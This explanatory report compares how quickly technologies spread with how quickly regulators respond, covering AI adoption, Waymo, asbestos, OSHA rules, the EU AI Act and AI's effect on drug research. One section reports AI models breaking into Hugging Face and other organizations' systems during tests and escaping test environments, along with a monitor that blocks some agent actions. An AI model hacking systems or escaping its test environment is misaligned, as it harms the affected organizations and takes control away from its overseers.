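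Programmers are the main exception to light use. Anthropic reports that people who use Claude Code, its AI tool for writing and editing software, spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. The share of software projects on GitHub that show signs of such tools more than doubled between late 2025 and mid-2026. These users chose a specialized tool, so they are not typical office workers, but they show that people can come to use an AI tool for much of their working week within a few years of its launch.

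#### Why use comes before productivity

In controlled studies, AI often makes people faster. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) cites one study in which call center staff became 14 percent more productive and another in which programmers finished tasks almost 56 percent faster. But it also cites a 2025 McKinsey survey in which more than 80 percent of companies using generative AI saw no tangible effect on overall profits.

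Both findings can be true, because typing a report faster doesn't help much if the report then waits a week for approval. When factories switched to electric power, they could save energy by replacing the belts that drove their machines with wires and motors, but they gained more by rearranging the machines, which no longer had to stand near a central engine. Offices may likewise have to change who does what before AI saves them much money.

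Products that work in tests can also perform poorly in practice. Second Thoughts describes a program from the software company Epic that was meant to detect sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in the company's tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. Finding such problems takes time, and each hospital has to check whether the program works with its own patients and staff.

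By 2026 it was still unclear how much generative AI had affected productivity. Baily and colleagues found "suggestive evidence" that it will raise productivity growth for a long time, but called its effect so far uncertain. The technology had improved greatly since the studies they cite, so the results of those studies probably understate what a company could gain today. They are better evidence of how long companies take to reorganize than of what the newest models can do.

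### Use inside the company

An AI developer can benefit from a new model by using it inside the company, before or without a public release. This *internal use* needs no advertising, sales contracts or customer support, and the staff already know how to work with AI. Anthropic used Mythos Preview heavily for programming and producing data while only selected customers had access.

An AI company's staff can use a new model to write code, run experiments and prepare the next model before most people know the new one exists. The products in earlier sections could not contribute to their own development in this way. Apple's engineers, for example, could not use a prototype iPod to design a better one.

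*Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which Anthropic published in September 2026, estimates that Claude "led" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* instead starts from 1 percent in March.

Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* reports that Anthropic examined internal records, such as Slack messages, and rated the work on a six-level scale from the research group Epoch AI. The scale runs from no AI involvement to AI working entirely without people. At the second-highest level, "leads", an AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. On more than 90 percent of the work, Claude either led or did large parts of a task under closer human direction. None of the work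 reached the highest level.

In August, about 30,000 AI agents (programs that use a model to carry out multi-step tasks) were working at any one time on Anthropic's main internal platform. A monitoring system checked their actions and blocked about one decision in 47,000.

The 26 percent is a company's estimate of its own work, and it measures the share of work that Claude leads, not how much faster the work goes. If Claude leads a quarter of the tasks but researchers still wait weeks for an experiment to finish, progress may barely speed up. In April, Anthropic said that Mythos Preview had improved more than the company's earlier trend predicted, but attributed this to causes other than AI speeding up research. It also judged that the model could not compress two years of progress into one, though it was less confident of this than it had been for any earlier model.

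METR, an outside nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, then studied the speed of Anthropic's AI development directly by interviewing staff and examining internal data. It concluded that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to an Associated Press story in ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Some of that increase may have come from additional chips and staff. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, wrote that AI was speeding up the company's research, but that "it's hard to say exactly how much".

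Outsiders can't easily check this conclusion. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic removed it to avoid helping competitors speed up. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. So the public can learn of a launch on the day it happens, but may learn about internal use only months later, and mostly from the company concerned.

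### Driverless cars

Driverless cars also depend on AI, but they took much longer to reach users. Brooks remembers a 1987 talk in which the German engineer Ernst Dickmanns showed a vehicle driving itself on a motorway near Munich. In 2007 DARPA, the US military's research agency, held a contest in which driverless vehicles had to follow traffic rules among other cars. Brooks thinks this contest first persuaded people that driverless cars were practical.

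Google started its own project soon afterwards, and Brooks rode in one of its cars on a highway in 2012. The project became the company Waymo, which opened a driverless service to the public around Phoenix, Arizona, in 2020. The time from invention to launch was 33 years, counting from the motorway demonstration. Waymo opened its service to everyone in San Francisco in 2024. By the end of 2025 it carried passengers in parts of five American metropolitan areas, and it has added others since.

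By August 2026 Waymo had permission to run about 4,000 vehicles in San Francisco, equal to roughly one percent of the cars registered there. In October 2025 Willison saw more Waymos than ordinary cars outside OpenAI's conference in the city, but local impressions can be misleading, since most American cities had no Waymos. The service was also still imperfect. On a recent trip home, the car left Brooks somewhere else, even after he had spent more than 20 minutes on the line with customer support.

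Waymo can send new software to all its cars at once, just as OpenAI can update ChatGPT. But it also has to buy and equip each car, find places to charge and clean it, and learn the streets of each new city. A car's mistake can kill someone, while a chatbot's is often harmless and the user can ask again. Waymo therefore has to show that its system works in rare and dangerous situations before it can remove the driver.

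Learning is also slower. Second Thoughts compares Waymo with AlphaZero, a program that became better at chess than any human after about three hours of training. AlphaZero played against itself, so each game took only moments and the result was immediately clear. Waymo uses simulations too, but it still has to check their accuracy on real roads. One night, for example, its cars gathered in a parking lot to wait for passengers and kept honking at one another, a problem that appeared only once many of them were in use.

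## How quickly do regulators and societies react?

Waymo could deal with its honking cars by changing their software. If a company can't or won't fix a problem, other people have to respond, which takes time. *Reaction time* is the time from the first public sign of a problem to a rule that officials can enforce.

A regulatory response has four stages. First, someone notices that a technology may be doing harm. Officials then decide that the harm calls for a rule, and a legislature or agency enacts one. Finally, the rule takes effect, and inspectors or courts enforce it. Enacting is the easiest stage to measure, because it leaves dated documents, but it isn't always the longest.

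### A century of asbestos

Asbestos is a fibrous mineral that resists fire. Mining began in Canada in 1879, and within 20 years manufacturers had developed more than 100 products from it. In 1898 Lucy Deane, one of Britain's first female factory inspectors, reported that the dust was injuring workers' lungs. *Asbestos*, by Gee and Greenberg, traces what happened next.

In 1906 a French inspector reported about 50 deaths among women in asbestos textile factories. That year a London doctor told a British government inquiry about a patient who had worked in a room with ten people and said he was the only one still alive. Nobody checked the story, and the inquiry did not list asbestos as a cause of industrial disease.

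The British government ordered a major study only after medical journals reported more cases of asbestosis, a lung disease, in the 1920s. Among the 363 workers examined, 66 percent of those with at least 20 years in the job had the disease, but none of those with less than four years did. The study came out in 1930, and Britain introduced the world's first asbestos dust rules in 1931.

Noticing the problem took 32 years, and deciding on and enacting rules took about one more. Enforcement then largely failed, with only two prosecutions between 1931 and 1968. The rules also did not cover people who worked with finished asbestos products, such as insulation workers, who were often at greater risk than factory staff. Britain and the EU adopted bans on all forms of asbestos in 1998 and 1999, a century after Deane's report.

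Asbestos diseases appear 10 to 40 years after a person breathes the dust. By the time doctors could measure the harm from one period's conditions, factories had become less dusty, and their owners could say that the new conditions were safe. Nobody could prove them wrong for another 20 years or more. Survivorship bias also obscured the harm, because workers pointed to the healthy pensioners at the factory's annual party and overlooked those who had died. Deane had warned against this mistake in 1898.

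Insurers reacted to asbestos sooner than governments did. By 1918, insurance companies in the United States and Canada were refusing to cover asbestos workers. Insurers could turn down business on suspicion alone, whereas Britain's factory department had decided in 1917 that it had too little evidence to act.

In the United States, even enacting a ban took decades. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) banned asbestos in 1989, but a court struck down most of the ban in 1991. According to EPA's *Biden-Harris Administration finalizes ban on ongoing uses of asbestos* (2024), the ruling also greatly weakened the agency's power over other chemicals. Congress restored that power in 2016, and the EPA issued a new ban in March 2024. That was 126 years after Deane's warning, according to Scientific American's *Asbestos Is Finally Banned in the U.S.* Some chlorine plants have up to 12 more years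 to finish converting their equipment.

The asbestos ban was still not secure. In 2025 the EPA proposed to spend about 30 months rewriting it, then dropped the idea a month later after protests, according to Star Tribune's *Trump administration pulls back on plans to rewrite Biden-era asbestos ban*. A federal appeals court dismissed the remaining lawsuits against the ban on November 19, 2026, as National Law Review's *Fifth Circuit Dismisses Challenges to EPA’s Asbestos Rule for Lack of Standing* reports. Two months earlier, the same court had struck down a similar EPA rule on the solvent methylene chloride.

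### Too early to know, too late to change

The British scholar David Collingridge described a general form of this problem in 1980. Early in a technology's life, people can change it easily but can't predict its effects on society. Once the harm is clear, so much of the economy depends on the technology that changing it is very difficult. He called this the "dilemma of control", according to Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism* (2018).

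Collingridge (1980), in *The social control of technology*, argues that technologies become hard to change later because of entrenched positions, competition, long lead times and large scale. The law review article *Social Control of Technological Risks* emphasizes the groups that form around a technology and gain from its survival. Asbestos producers, for example, formed cartels that held back substitutes, and workers who needed their jobs often sided with their employers.

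But the asbestos record doesn't fit the first half of the dilemma well. Deane and the French inspector had found serious harm by 1906, when use was still low. Officials could have surveyed workers' health then, as they eventually did in 1928, so much of the ignorance came from a failure to look. Acting decades later was still worthwhile. A Dutch study estimated that banning asbestos in 1965 rather than 1993 would have spared the Netherlands about 34,000 victims.

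Legal scholars use the term *pacing problem* for the gap between fast technological change and slow legal change. The gap can leave a new technology under rules written for an older one, or under no rules at all. Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, recommends "soft law", such as voluntary codes and professional guidelines. Organizations can adopt these without waiting for a legislature, but they can also ignore them. In *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem*, Marchant accepts that soft law is far from perfect but argues that it is better than the alternatives.

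Some of the delay in regulation is deliberate. The American Academy of Actuaries' *The Pacing Problem Unplugged* points out that regulators often wait for more information because a new technology may fail on its own, and because early rules may be too strict or too weak. Detailed rules for video telephones in 1970 would have been wasted effort, since AT&T soon gave up on its Picturephone. Waiting is reasonable when the harm grows slowly and people can undo it, but much riskier when the first serious harm could be very large.

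### How long ordinary rules take

Asbestos is famous because the delay in regulating it was so long, so it can't give a base rate for regulation. A better source is *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The report covers all 58 significant standards that the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) issued between 1981 and 2010.

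OSHA took an average of 93 months from first public notice to final rule. The shortest case took 15 months, and the longest, a rule on scaffolds, took 19 years. On average, OSHA spent more than half of the time preparing a proposal, and the remaining 39 months turning it into a final rule.

During that preparation, OSHA staff meet employers and unions, assess the risk, and visit workplaces to find out whether each affected industry could follow the rule and afford it. Designing an industry-wide survey and getting permission for it takes at least a year. If the rule would cost many small firms a lot, a panel of their representatives must review it, which adds about eight months. Once the White House budget office has checked the draft, OSHA publishes it, takes comments and holds hearings. Afterwards, opponents can challenge the rule in court.

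The 93-month average understates OSHA's full reaction time because it leaves out the period before OSHA announced that it was working on a problem. It is also biased downward because GAO could count only finished standards. GAO could not count the rule for silica dust, which damages the lungs, because OSHA began working on it in 1997 and did not complete it until 2016.

However, OSHA is slower than most agencies. Insurance Journal's *OSHA Hit for Taking Too Long to Adopt Workplace Safety Rules* (2012) reports that OSHA takes about 50 percent longer to adopt safety rules than the EPA takes to adopt its rules, and at least twice as long as the Transportation Department. That implies roughly five years at the EPA and under four at the Transportation Department. Courts demand stronger evidence from OSHA than from most agencies, and OSHA covers nearly every industry in the country.

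Deadlines seem to speed up the process. Congress or a court set a timetable for nine of the 58 standards, and these took 55 months on average, compared with about 100 for the rest. Congress also excused OSHA from some of the usual steps for at least three of the nine, so the deadlines may not explain the whole difference.

More staff can also speed up a rule. OSHA usually assigns about five people to a new standard, but in the late 1990s it put nearly 50 full-time staff on an ergonomics standard, which dealt with injuries from heavy or repetitive work. It finished the rule a year after proposing it, but delayed other projects. Congress canceled the rule a few months later. The fastest of the 58 standards took 15 months and set exposure limits for more than 400 air pollutants. A court threw it out in 1992 because OSHA had not shown that each substance posed a significant risk. These two were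 the only standards in the study that Congress or the courts overturned completely.

### The first AI laws

The European Union's AI Act took 39 months to go from formal proposal to entry into force, about as long as an average OSHA rule takes. The Council of the EU's *Timeline* begins in October 2020, when European leaders asked the European Commission, the EU's executive, for a clear definition of high-risk AI. The Commission proposed the law on April 21, 2021. Member states agreed on their position on December 6, 2022, six days after ChatGPT's launch, and reached a deal with the European Parliament a year later. The Act entered into force on August 1, 2024.

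Most of the Act's duties did not apply on that date. Eight bans, including one on social scoring, took effect in February 2025. Companies that make general-purpose models, such as the one behind ChatGPT, had to follow separate rules from August 2025, but the Commission gained the power to enforce those rules only on August 2, 2026. The original proposal had no separate rules for such models because it focused on particular uses of AI, and lawmakers added them during the negotiations. For this part of the Act, ChatGPT's launch is therefore a fairer starting point for measuring reaction time than the 2021 proposal.

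The rules for high-risk uses, such as choosing job applicants or deciding who gets a loan, will take longest. Lawmakers first set them to apply in August 2026, or August 2027 for AI built into products such as medical devices. In 2026 the EU postponed those dates to December 2, 2027, and August 2, 2028. The law that made the change, the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), cites delays in writing technical standards and setting up national authorities. COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI* notes that the Act's transparency duties still applied from August 2, 2026. For example, a chatbot's maker must ensure that users know they are talking to a machine.

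The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo thinks the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding, and that postponing the requirements does not improve them. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) calls the changes "more cosmetic than real". The delay also leaves people without the planned protection for longer.

The amendment itself took only about eight months. The Commission proposed it on November 19, 2025, and it entered into force on July 27, 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Along the way, lawmakers added a ban on AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists the ban as the ninth prohibited practice, effective from December 2026. Lawmakers can therefore regulate a new problem in about a year if most of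 them agree and a suitable bill is already moving through the legislature.

American states have enacted narrower laws in less time. California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 53 in January 2025. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September, and it took effect on January 1, 2026, about a year after its introduction. But Newsom had vetoed Wiener's stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024, and counting from the introduction of that bill, California took almost two years.

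New York legislators introduced the RAISE Act in March 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, 22 months after its introduction. Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, takes effect at the start of 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes it as the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large AI developers, starting in 2028 ("Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI", July 2026).

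| Law or duty | Enacted | Applies from | Time since ChatGPT's launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU: first eight bans | June 2024 | February 2025 | 2 years 2 months |
| California: SB 53 | September 2025 | January 2026 | 3 years 1 month |
| EU: Commission's powers over general-purpose models | June 2024 | August 2026 | 3 years 8 months |
| New York: RAISE Act | December 2025 | January 2027 | 4 years 1 month |
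| Illinois: SB 315 | July 2026 | January 2027 | 4 years 1 month |
| EU: most high-risk uses | June 2024 | December 2027 | 5 years |
| EU: high-risk AI in products | June 2024 | August 2028 | 5 years 8 months |

The state laws were quicker partly because they require less. California and New York require large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. Neither state has to approve a model before its release. These duties mainly shorten the noticing stage, which was the longest for asbestos in Britain. SB 53 also requires large developers to send California summaries of how they assess catastrophic risks from models they use internally.

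### Reactions within days

Regulators can act much faster when they don't need a new rule. The table gives some examples, chosen for their speed.

| Event | Response | Time |
|---|---|---|
| A panel blows out of a Boeing 737 MAX 9 in flight, January 5, 2024 | The US aviation regulator grounds 171 aircraft | 1 day |
| A Boeing 737 MAX 8 crashes in Ethiopia, March 10, 2019 | The United States grounds the 737 MAX | 3 days |
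| People in Chicago die from poisoned Tylenol capsules, from September 29, 1982 | The maker recalls the painkiller nationwide | 6 days |
| ChatGPT exposes some users' data, March 20, 2023 | Italy's data protection authority orders OpenAI to stop using Italians' data | 10 days |
| A driverless Cruise car drags a pedestrian, October 2, 2023 | California suspends the company's driverless permits | 22 days |
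| Chicago poisonings, as above | A federal rule requires tamper-resistant packaging for such medicines | 37 days |
| Meta announces limits on rival chatbots in WhatsApp, October 2025 | The European Commission opens a competition case | about 2 months |

In each of these cases, the authorities already had the power they needed. Italy, for example, used the EU's data protection law, which the Commission proposed in 2012 and which applied from 2018. Italy's ten-day response therefore depended on more than six years of earlier lawmaking, much as Apple's nine and a half months depended on years of work by others.

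General laws can be useful even when lawmakers did not foresee the new technology. The European Commission's case over Meta's use of AI in WhatsApp relies on ordinary competition law. Mondaq's *AI Tools Under The Antitrust Spotlight* argues that the EU's newer law for large digital platforms seems poorly suited to AI markets. Business Day's *EU launches competition probe into Meta over use of AI in WhatsApp* (2025) reports that the Commission opened its case before Meta's policy fully applied. Italy's competition authority, which had been investigating since July, ordered Meta in December to suspend the policy.

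Most of these events were also visible, and the link between the harm and the product was obvious. An air crash is news within minutes, while an asbestos worker might die decades after leaving the factory. Even after a crash, though, the product's role can be in doubt. Another 737 MAX had crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, and the American regulator told pilots how to handle the suspected fault while Boeing worked on a fix. The regulator itself estimated that there would be about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime if nothing changed. The grounding came 135 days after that first crash.

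Officials can also act faster when they know which company to address and the company can stop the harm quickly. ChatGPT runs on computers that OpenAI controls, so the company could cut off Italian users within about a day of the order's publication. It restored the service four weeks later, after adding privacy information and age checks. If OpenAI had let people download the model, an order to the company could not have removed the copies from their computers. Asbestos was even harder to withdraw because it was already in buildings, ships and car brakes.

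Emergency powers may not speed up regulation if their legal conditions are too strict. OSHA may issue a temporary standard without the usual steps when workers face "grave danger", but it then has six months to produce a permanent one. It used this power nine times between 1971 and 1983, and courts blocked or overturned at least part of five of those standards. One of the five, issued in 1983, would have tightened the limit on asbestos exposure. OSHA estimated that six months of lower exposure would prevent at least 80 eventual deaths, but the court found the estimate too uncertain.

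OSHA did not use the power again until the COVID-19 pandemic. In January 2022 the Supreme Court blocked its emergency rule requiring large employers to have staff vaccinated or tested. The mine safety agency issued five emergency standards between 1987 and GAO's 2012 study, none of which faced a legal challenge. It deals with one industry, and its inspectors visit every mine at least twice a year, so they already know the conditions.

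Companies sometimes act before regulators do. After doctors linked diacetyl, a butter flavoring, to severe lung disease in microwave popcorn factories, manufacturers improved ventilation and used less of the chemical or replaced it. This made it harder for OSHA to justify an emergency rule. The quick response protected workers in those factories, but OSHA still had no specific standard for other workers who used the chemical.

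#### The Commission's questions to Anthropic and OpenAI

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked Hugging Face. On July 30 Anthropic said Claude models had broken into the systems of three organizations during cybersecurity tests. The next day the European Commission said both companies had told it about the incidents before making them public, according to The Indian Express's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The Commission's enforcement powers over such models began on August 2.

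The formal steps took longer. The EU's technology commissioner called a meeting of scientific advisers on October 9. The Commission then sent Anthropic and OpenAI detailed questions about safety, outside testing and monitoring, as Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports. On December 4, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that formal proceedings could begin that month or in January. The Commission can fine a company up to 3 percent of its yearly sales.

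The first contact was almost immediate, the written questions took two to three months, and formal proceedings will have taken at least four months. This is far quicker than making a new law, and it happened in the first months of the Commission's new powers. But asking questions doesn't change how a company tests its models, and no one can say how long it takes to impose a binding remedy until the Commission finishes an investigation.

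### Approval before launch

A government can avoid much of this delay by making companies prove a product is safe before they sell it. Medicines are the best-known example. If a dangerous drug fails its trials, it never reaches the market, so officials don't have to react to patients' deaths after launch.

The United States introduced this system after a disaster. In 1937 an American company dissolved a new antibacterial drug in a poisonous liquid, and more than 100 people died. No law required the company to test the mixture. Officials could seize it mainly because the company had sold it as an "elixir", which falsely implied that it contained alcohol. In June 1938, less than a year after the first deaths, Congress required companies to prove that new drugs were safe before selling them. The requirement covered every later drug, so the delay did not have to be repeated.

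A West German company began selling thalidomide as a sedative in 1957, and it caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 children worldwide. Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration, kept asking for better evidence and never approved it. But the American distributor had already given it to more than 1,000 doctors as an experimental drug. About 20,000 patients took it, and at least 17 children in the United States were born with defects. US law controlled sales much more strictly than testing until Congress tightened the rules for trials in 1962.

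Approval also works only if the tests cover the right harm and run for long enough. A three-year trial of asbestos dust would probably have found no asbestosis, since the British study of 1930 found none among people with less than four years' exposure. An AI regulator would have to choose which abilities and behaviors to test, and decide whether each update needs a new approval. The rule on updates would matter a great deal for a company like OpenAI, which can release new versions only months apart.

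The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems are its closest equivalent to drug approval. Developers will have to show that these systems meet the requirements before selling them, though in many cases they can do the assessment themselves. Because the EU postponed these rules, companies could still launch most such systems in 2026 without that assessment.

A model used internally can cause harm before its launch, as thalidomide did when it was supplied experimentally. The AI Act has exemptions for research, and some lawyers argue that it does not cover models still in testing. A Commission official told reporters that the Act does not apply during testing, but does once a model escapes the test environment and affects the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case. If the companies challenge that interpretation, a court will have to decide.

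## Could advanced AI shorten the development of other technologies?

People did the thinking in nearly all the projects described so far. If an AI could do that work a hundred times as fast, a technology that once would have taken decades might take only months, and past development times would be a poor guide to how soon it could arrive. But engineers and scientists spend much of a project waiting for an experiment to finish, a factory to open or a regulator to decide, and faster thinking does not automatically shorten those waits.

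### How much faster thinking can save

A project's time can be divided into two parts. One is thinking work, such as reading, designing, calculating, writing software and deciding what to try next. The other consists of experiments, trials, making tools, construction and approval. Let *f* be the share of the time that AI speeds up, and *s* the factor by which it does so. The whole project then becomes faster by a factor of

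1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*)

Computer scientists call this rule Amdahl's law and use it to calculate how much faster a whole system gets when only part of it speeds up.

A hypothetical project takes ten years when people do everything, and AI can do the thinking 100 times as fast. If thinking takes up 40 percent of the time, AI cuts those four years to about two weeks, but the other six years remain, so the project still takes about six years. If thinking takes up 90 percent, AI cuts nine years to about a month, and the project takes about 1.1 years.

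| Speed of the thinking work | Thinking is 40% of the time | Thinking is 90% of the time | Thinking is 99% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times as fast | 8 years | 5.5 years | 5 years |
| 10 times as fast | 6.4 years | 1.9 years | 1.1 years |
| 100 times as fast | 6 years | 1.1 years | 2.4 months |
| instant | 6 years | 1 year | 5 weeks |

In the 40 percent case, raising the speedup from 10 times to 100 times saves only about four months, while extending AI to more of the work saves years.

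*f* varies widely between projects. Instant design would have saved Moderna only two of the 342 days its COVID-19 vaccine took. In contrast, Linus Torvalds spent most of his first days on Git writing code, nearly all of which an AI could have written.

The studies of development time in earlier sections did not measure *f*. The fraction *f* may be larger than it looks, because projects also wait for people to become available. For example, AI workers could have cleared the backlog at the baby-care company near Vienna even if they had worked no faster than its engineers.

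### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes that AI only speeds up some of a project's steps, but AI could also change the steps themselves.

AI could shorten development by improving designs so that they need fewer rounds of testing. The Danish drug company Novo Nordisk used to go through about eight rounds of designing, making and testing a new molecule, each lasting eight weeks. With AI it needs about three rounds of four weeks, according to Ya Libnan's *AI is shrinking drug discovery timelines Big Pharma says* (2026). That cuts the total from about 64 weeks to about 12. Shorter rounds alone would have cut it to about 32 weeks, so much of the saving came from needing fewer rounds.

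Sometimes AI can help a company leave out a whole step of development. The French drugmaker Sanofi said it saved at least a year on an asthma treatment because AI helped it skip a study for choosing the dose.

Simulation can replace some physical tests with calculations. Beasley (2026) reports in *AI companies run virtual human drug trials* that some simulated trials take a month or less, while trials in people take years. In July 2026 the startup BioinvestGPT predicted that a Novartis drug for a rare muscular dystrophy would bring little benefit, and two months later the real trial missed its goal. One correct prediction is weak evidence that the method works, and companies mainly use such simulations to decide which real trials are worth running.

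The formula also assumes that steps follow one another. When they overlap, only the longest chain of dependent steps determines the finishing date. If staff write a report while a two-year trial is running, writing it faster does not finish the project sooner. But AI could make it easier to try many designs at once, much as General Groves paid for several ways of separating uranium. A project that did this would need enough laboratories to test them all.

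Faster early research can slow later stages of development. Jean-Philippe Vert, who runs the AI biology company Bioptimus, warns in Technology Networks' *AI Is Accelerating Drug Discovery, but Patients Will Prove Its True Value* that too many new drugs will reach clinical trials. Companies already struggle to find enough patients, so some of the time saved in the laboratory could be lost waiting for trial participants.

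### What AI has done for medicines so far

Drug companies now use AI at nearly every stage of development, and the largest reported time savings come at the beginning. The review *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery* reports that Insilico Medicine used AI to choose a biological target for a lung disease and design a drug against it in about 18 months, instead of the usual four to five years. BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise* reports that 22 Insilico candidates each took 12 to 18 months to be selected for further testing, compared with a typical two and a half to four years.

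Suppose a medicine normally takes 12 years to develop, including four and a half before the first human trial. If AI cuts that early part to 18 months, the early part goes three times as fast, but the whole project still takes nine years, which is only a third faster. Even if the early part took no time at all, the rest would take seven and a half years.

Some researchers expect a smaller gain. *Pharma Learns to Share as Their AI Demands More Data* quotes one who says that a medicine takes 10 to 20 years from the discovery of its target, and that AI may cut the first year to six months.

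AI also helps organize trials. *Drugmakers turn to AI to speed trials and regulatory submissions* (Fick and Erman, 2026) reports that Novartis used it to choose hospitals for a 14,000-participant heart study in a two-hour meeting, a job that usually takes four to six weeks. The British company GSK aims to speed up all its trials by 15 percent with AI and other digital tools. These savings are useful, but patients still have to take the drug long enough to show whether it works. The review *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* cites an average of 10.8 years for the three stages of cancer trials.

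Paperwork has become faster too. The drug company Merck says it cut the time needed for the first draft of a trial report from 180 hours to 80. *Faster but Not Truer, Part 2* warns that this and similar figures all come from companies that use or sell the tools, and that no independent group has replicated them. Writing hours are also a poor measure of delay. Certara, which sells writing software, estimates that a trial report needs about 120 hours of writing, but that final approval comes an average of 83 days after the trial's data are complete.

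AI might do more good by picking drugs that work. Drugs from companies built around AI have passed the first stage of human trials 80 to 90 percent of the time, compared with 40 to 65 percent for the industry. They have passed the second stage, which tests whether a drug helps patients, about 40 percent of the time. BioSpace compares this with an industry average of 29 percent, but the cancer review puts the historical average at about 40 percent, which would mean no improvement. There have been few such trials, and many of the drugs act on well-understood biology, where safety problems are less likely.

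PitchBook, a firm that sells data to investors, thinks AI could raise the share of drug candidates that succeed from about 8 percent to about 18 percent. That would more than double the number of new medicines from the same number of candidates. It would not make any one medicine arrive sooner, except where a company succeeds on its second attempt instead of its fifth.

Medicines are hard to develop faster because the law requires long trials in people. Headphones don't need such trials, so the same speedup in design would affect a larger share of the project. The manufacturer would still have to wait for molds, parts and factory time.

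### Choosing better experiments

A researcher who chooses experiments well needs fewer of them. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured this skill in AI research, where an experiment might mean training a small model on different data. It tested 20 AI models released since 2023 on eight problems. The model being tested could only propose experiments and interpret the results. A separate AI, which was the same in every test, wrote the code and ran it on a single chip. Each attempt ended after 40 hours of chip time or 120 hours in total.

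The researchers also recruited 24 human experts, who worked under the same limits and could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. At least two experts attempted each problem, and the best attempt served as the baseline. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as that baseline, so it typically needed less than half the chip time to reach an equally good result. This estimate is uncertain because there were only eight problems, and the plausible range is 1.15 to 4.4.

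This efficiency doubled about every 14 months until December 2025 and about every three months afterwards. The quality of the final results, measured against the experts' results, did not accelerate in this way and doubled about every 15 months over the whole period. The newest models reach an expert's result much sooner than older ones did, but they have not started to surpass it at the same pace.

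Jaffe and Sherburn had another AI check 540 of the models' solutions for original ideas. It found new combinations and modifications of known methods, but no component new to the research literature. The human experts' solutions contained none either, so the short, well-defined problems may have left little need for invention. The models were worse than the best experts at telling a real improvement from chance. Claude Fable 5.1, for example, rarely repeated an experiment to see whether the result held.

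A similar gain in physical research would shorten projects considerably. Suppose the ten-year project above, with 40 percent thinking, also requires four years of experiments and two of construction and approval. If better choices made the experiments 2.3 times as efficient, they would take 1.7 years instead of four. The whole project would then take about 3.8 years, compared with six under the formula alone.

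But TasteVal's problems suited AI unusually well, because scoring a solution usually took under ten minutes and gave a clear answer. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the problems, the two models they tested became roughly half as efficient, although four problems are too few to be sure of the drop. Crash tests and drug trials take weeks or years and often give ambiguous results, so an AI would have far fewer chances to learn from its mistakes.

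Novo Nordisk's figures offer some evidence that the skill extends to physical work. The number of rounds, which involved real chemistry, fell from eight to three, a 2.7-fold reduction. But this is one company's account of one early stage, and no comparable test exists for whole products such as cars or power plants.

### Bottlenecks in research

In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), the Northwestern University economist Benjamin Jones applies similar reasoning to whole fields of research. He argues that predicting AI's effect on a field requires estimating what share of research tasks AI can do, how well it does them, and how strongly progress depends on the remaining tasks.

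Jones measures the strength of these bottlenecks with a number, θ (theta). When θ is 1, progress follows the ordinary average, so speeding up one task can raise overall progress without limit. When θ is −1, progress follows the harmonic mean, in which the slowest tasks count most. Suppose a field has two equally important tasks, both done at speed 1. If one becomes infinitely fast, the harmonic mean rises only to 2. Amdahl's law works the same way. An earlier study that Jones co-wrote estimated θ at about −1 for the typical field, but it looked at how people's contributions combine in teams, and machines' contributions may combine differently.

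Roughly a third of research spending goes on equipment, buildings and materials rather than researchers' pay. If everything in that third became infinitely productive, the speed-up formula, with *f* equal to one third, would give a gain of 1.5 times. Jones gets 2.25 times, because laboratories can move the money they save to the remaining tasks and speed those up by 1.5 times as well. AI can't replace a telescope or a building, and if it can improve only half of that third, the gain falls from 2.25 to 1.44 times.

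The extra gain depends on whether more money would speed up development. Money can pay for more researchers, but it can't shorten a trial that has to wait for a slow disease to progress.

Progress accelerates much more when AI takes over work that people do now. In Jones's model, however intelligent the AI was, progress could become at most four times as fast if AI did a quarter of researchers' tasks, and at most 225 times as fast if it did 90 percent of them. Both limits assume that every machine in the laboratory also becomes infinitely productive, so the real gains would be lower.

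Jones supports his view with cases in which machines already far outperform people. A computer can finish in a minute a calculation that would take an economist a lifetime by hand, but economics has not advanced nearly as fast. AlphaFold, an AI program that predicts the shapes of proteins, contributed to a Nobel Prize but has not greatly sped up drug design as a whole. In the talk *AI in Research & Development*, Jones (2026) adds the example of GNoME, a program that suggested about ten times as many stable materials as scientists already knew, though somebody still has to find out which of them are useful.

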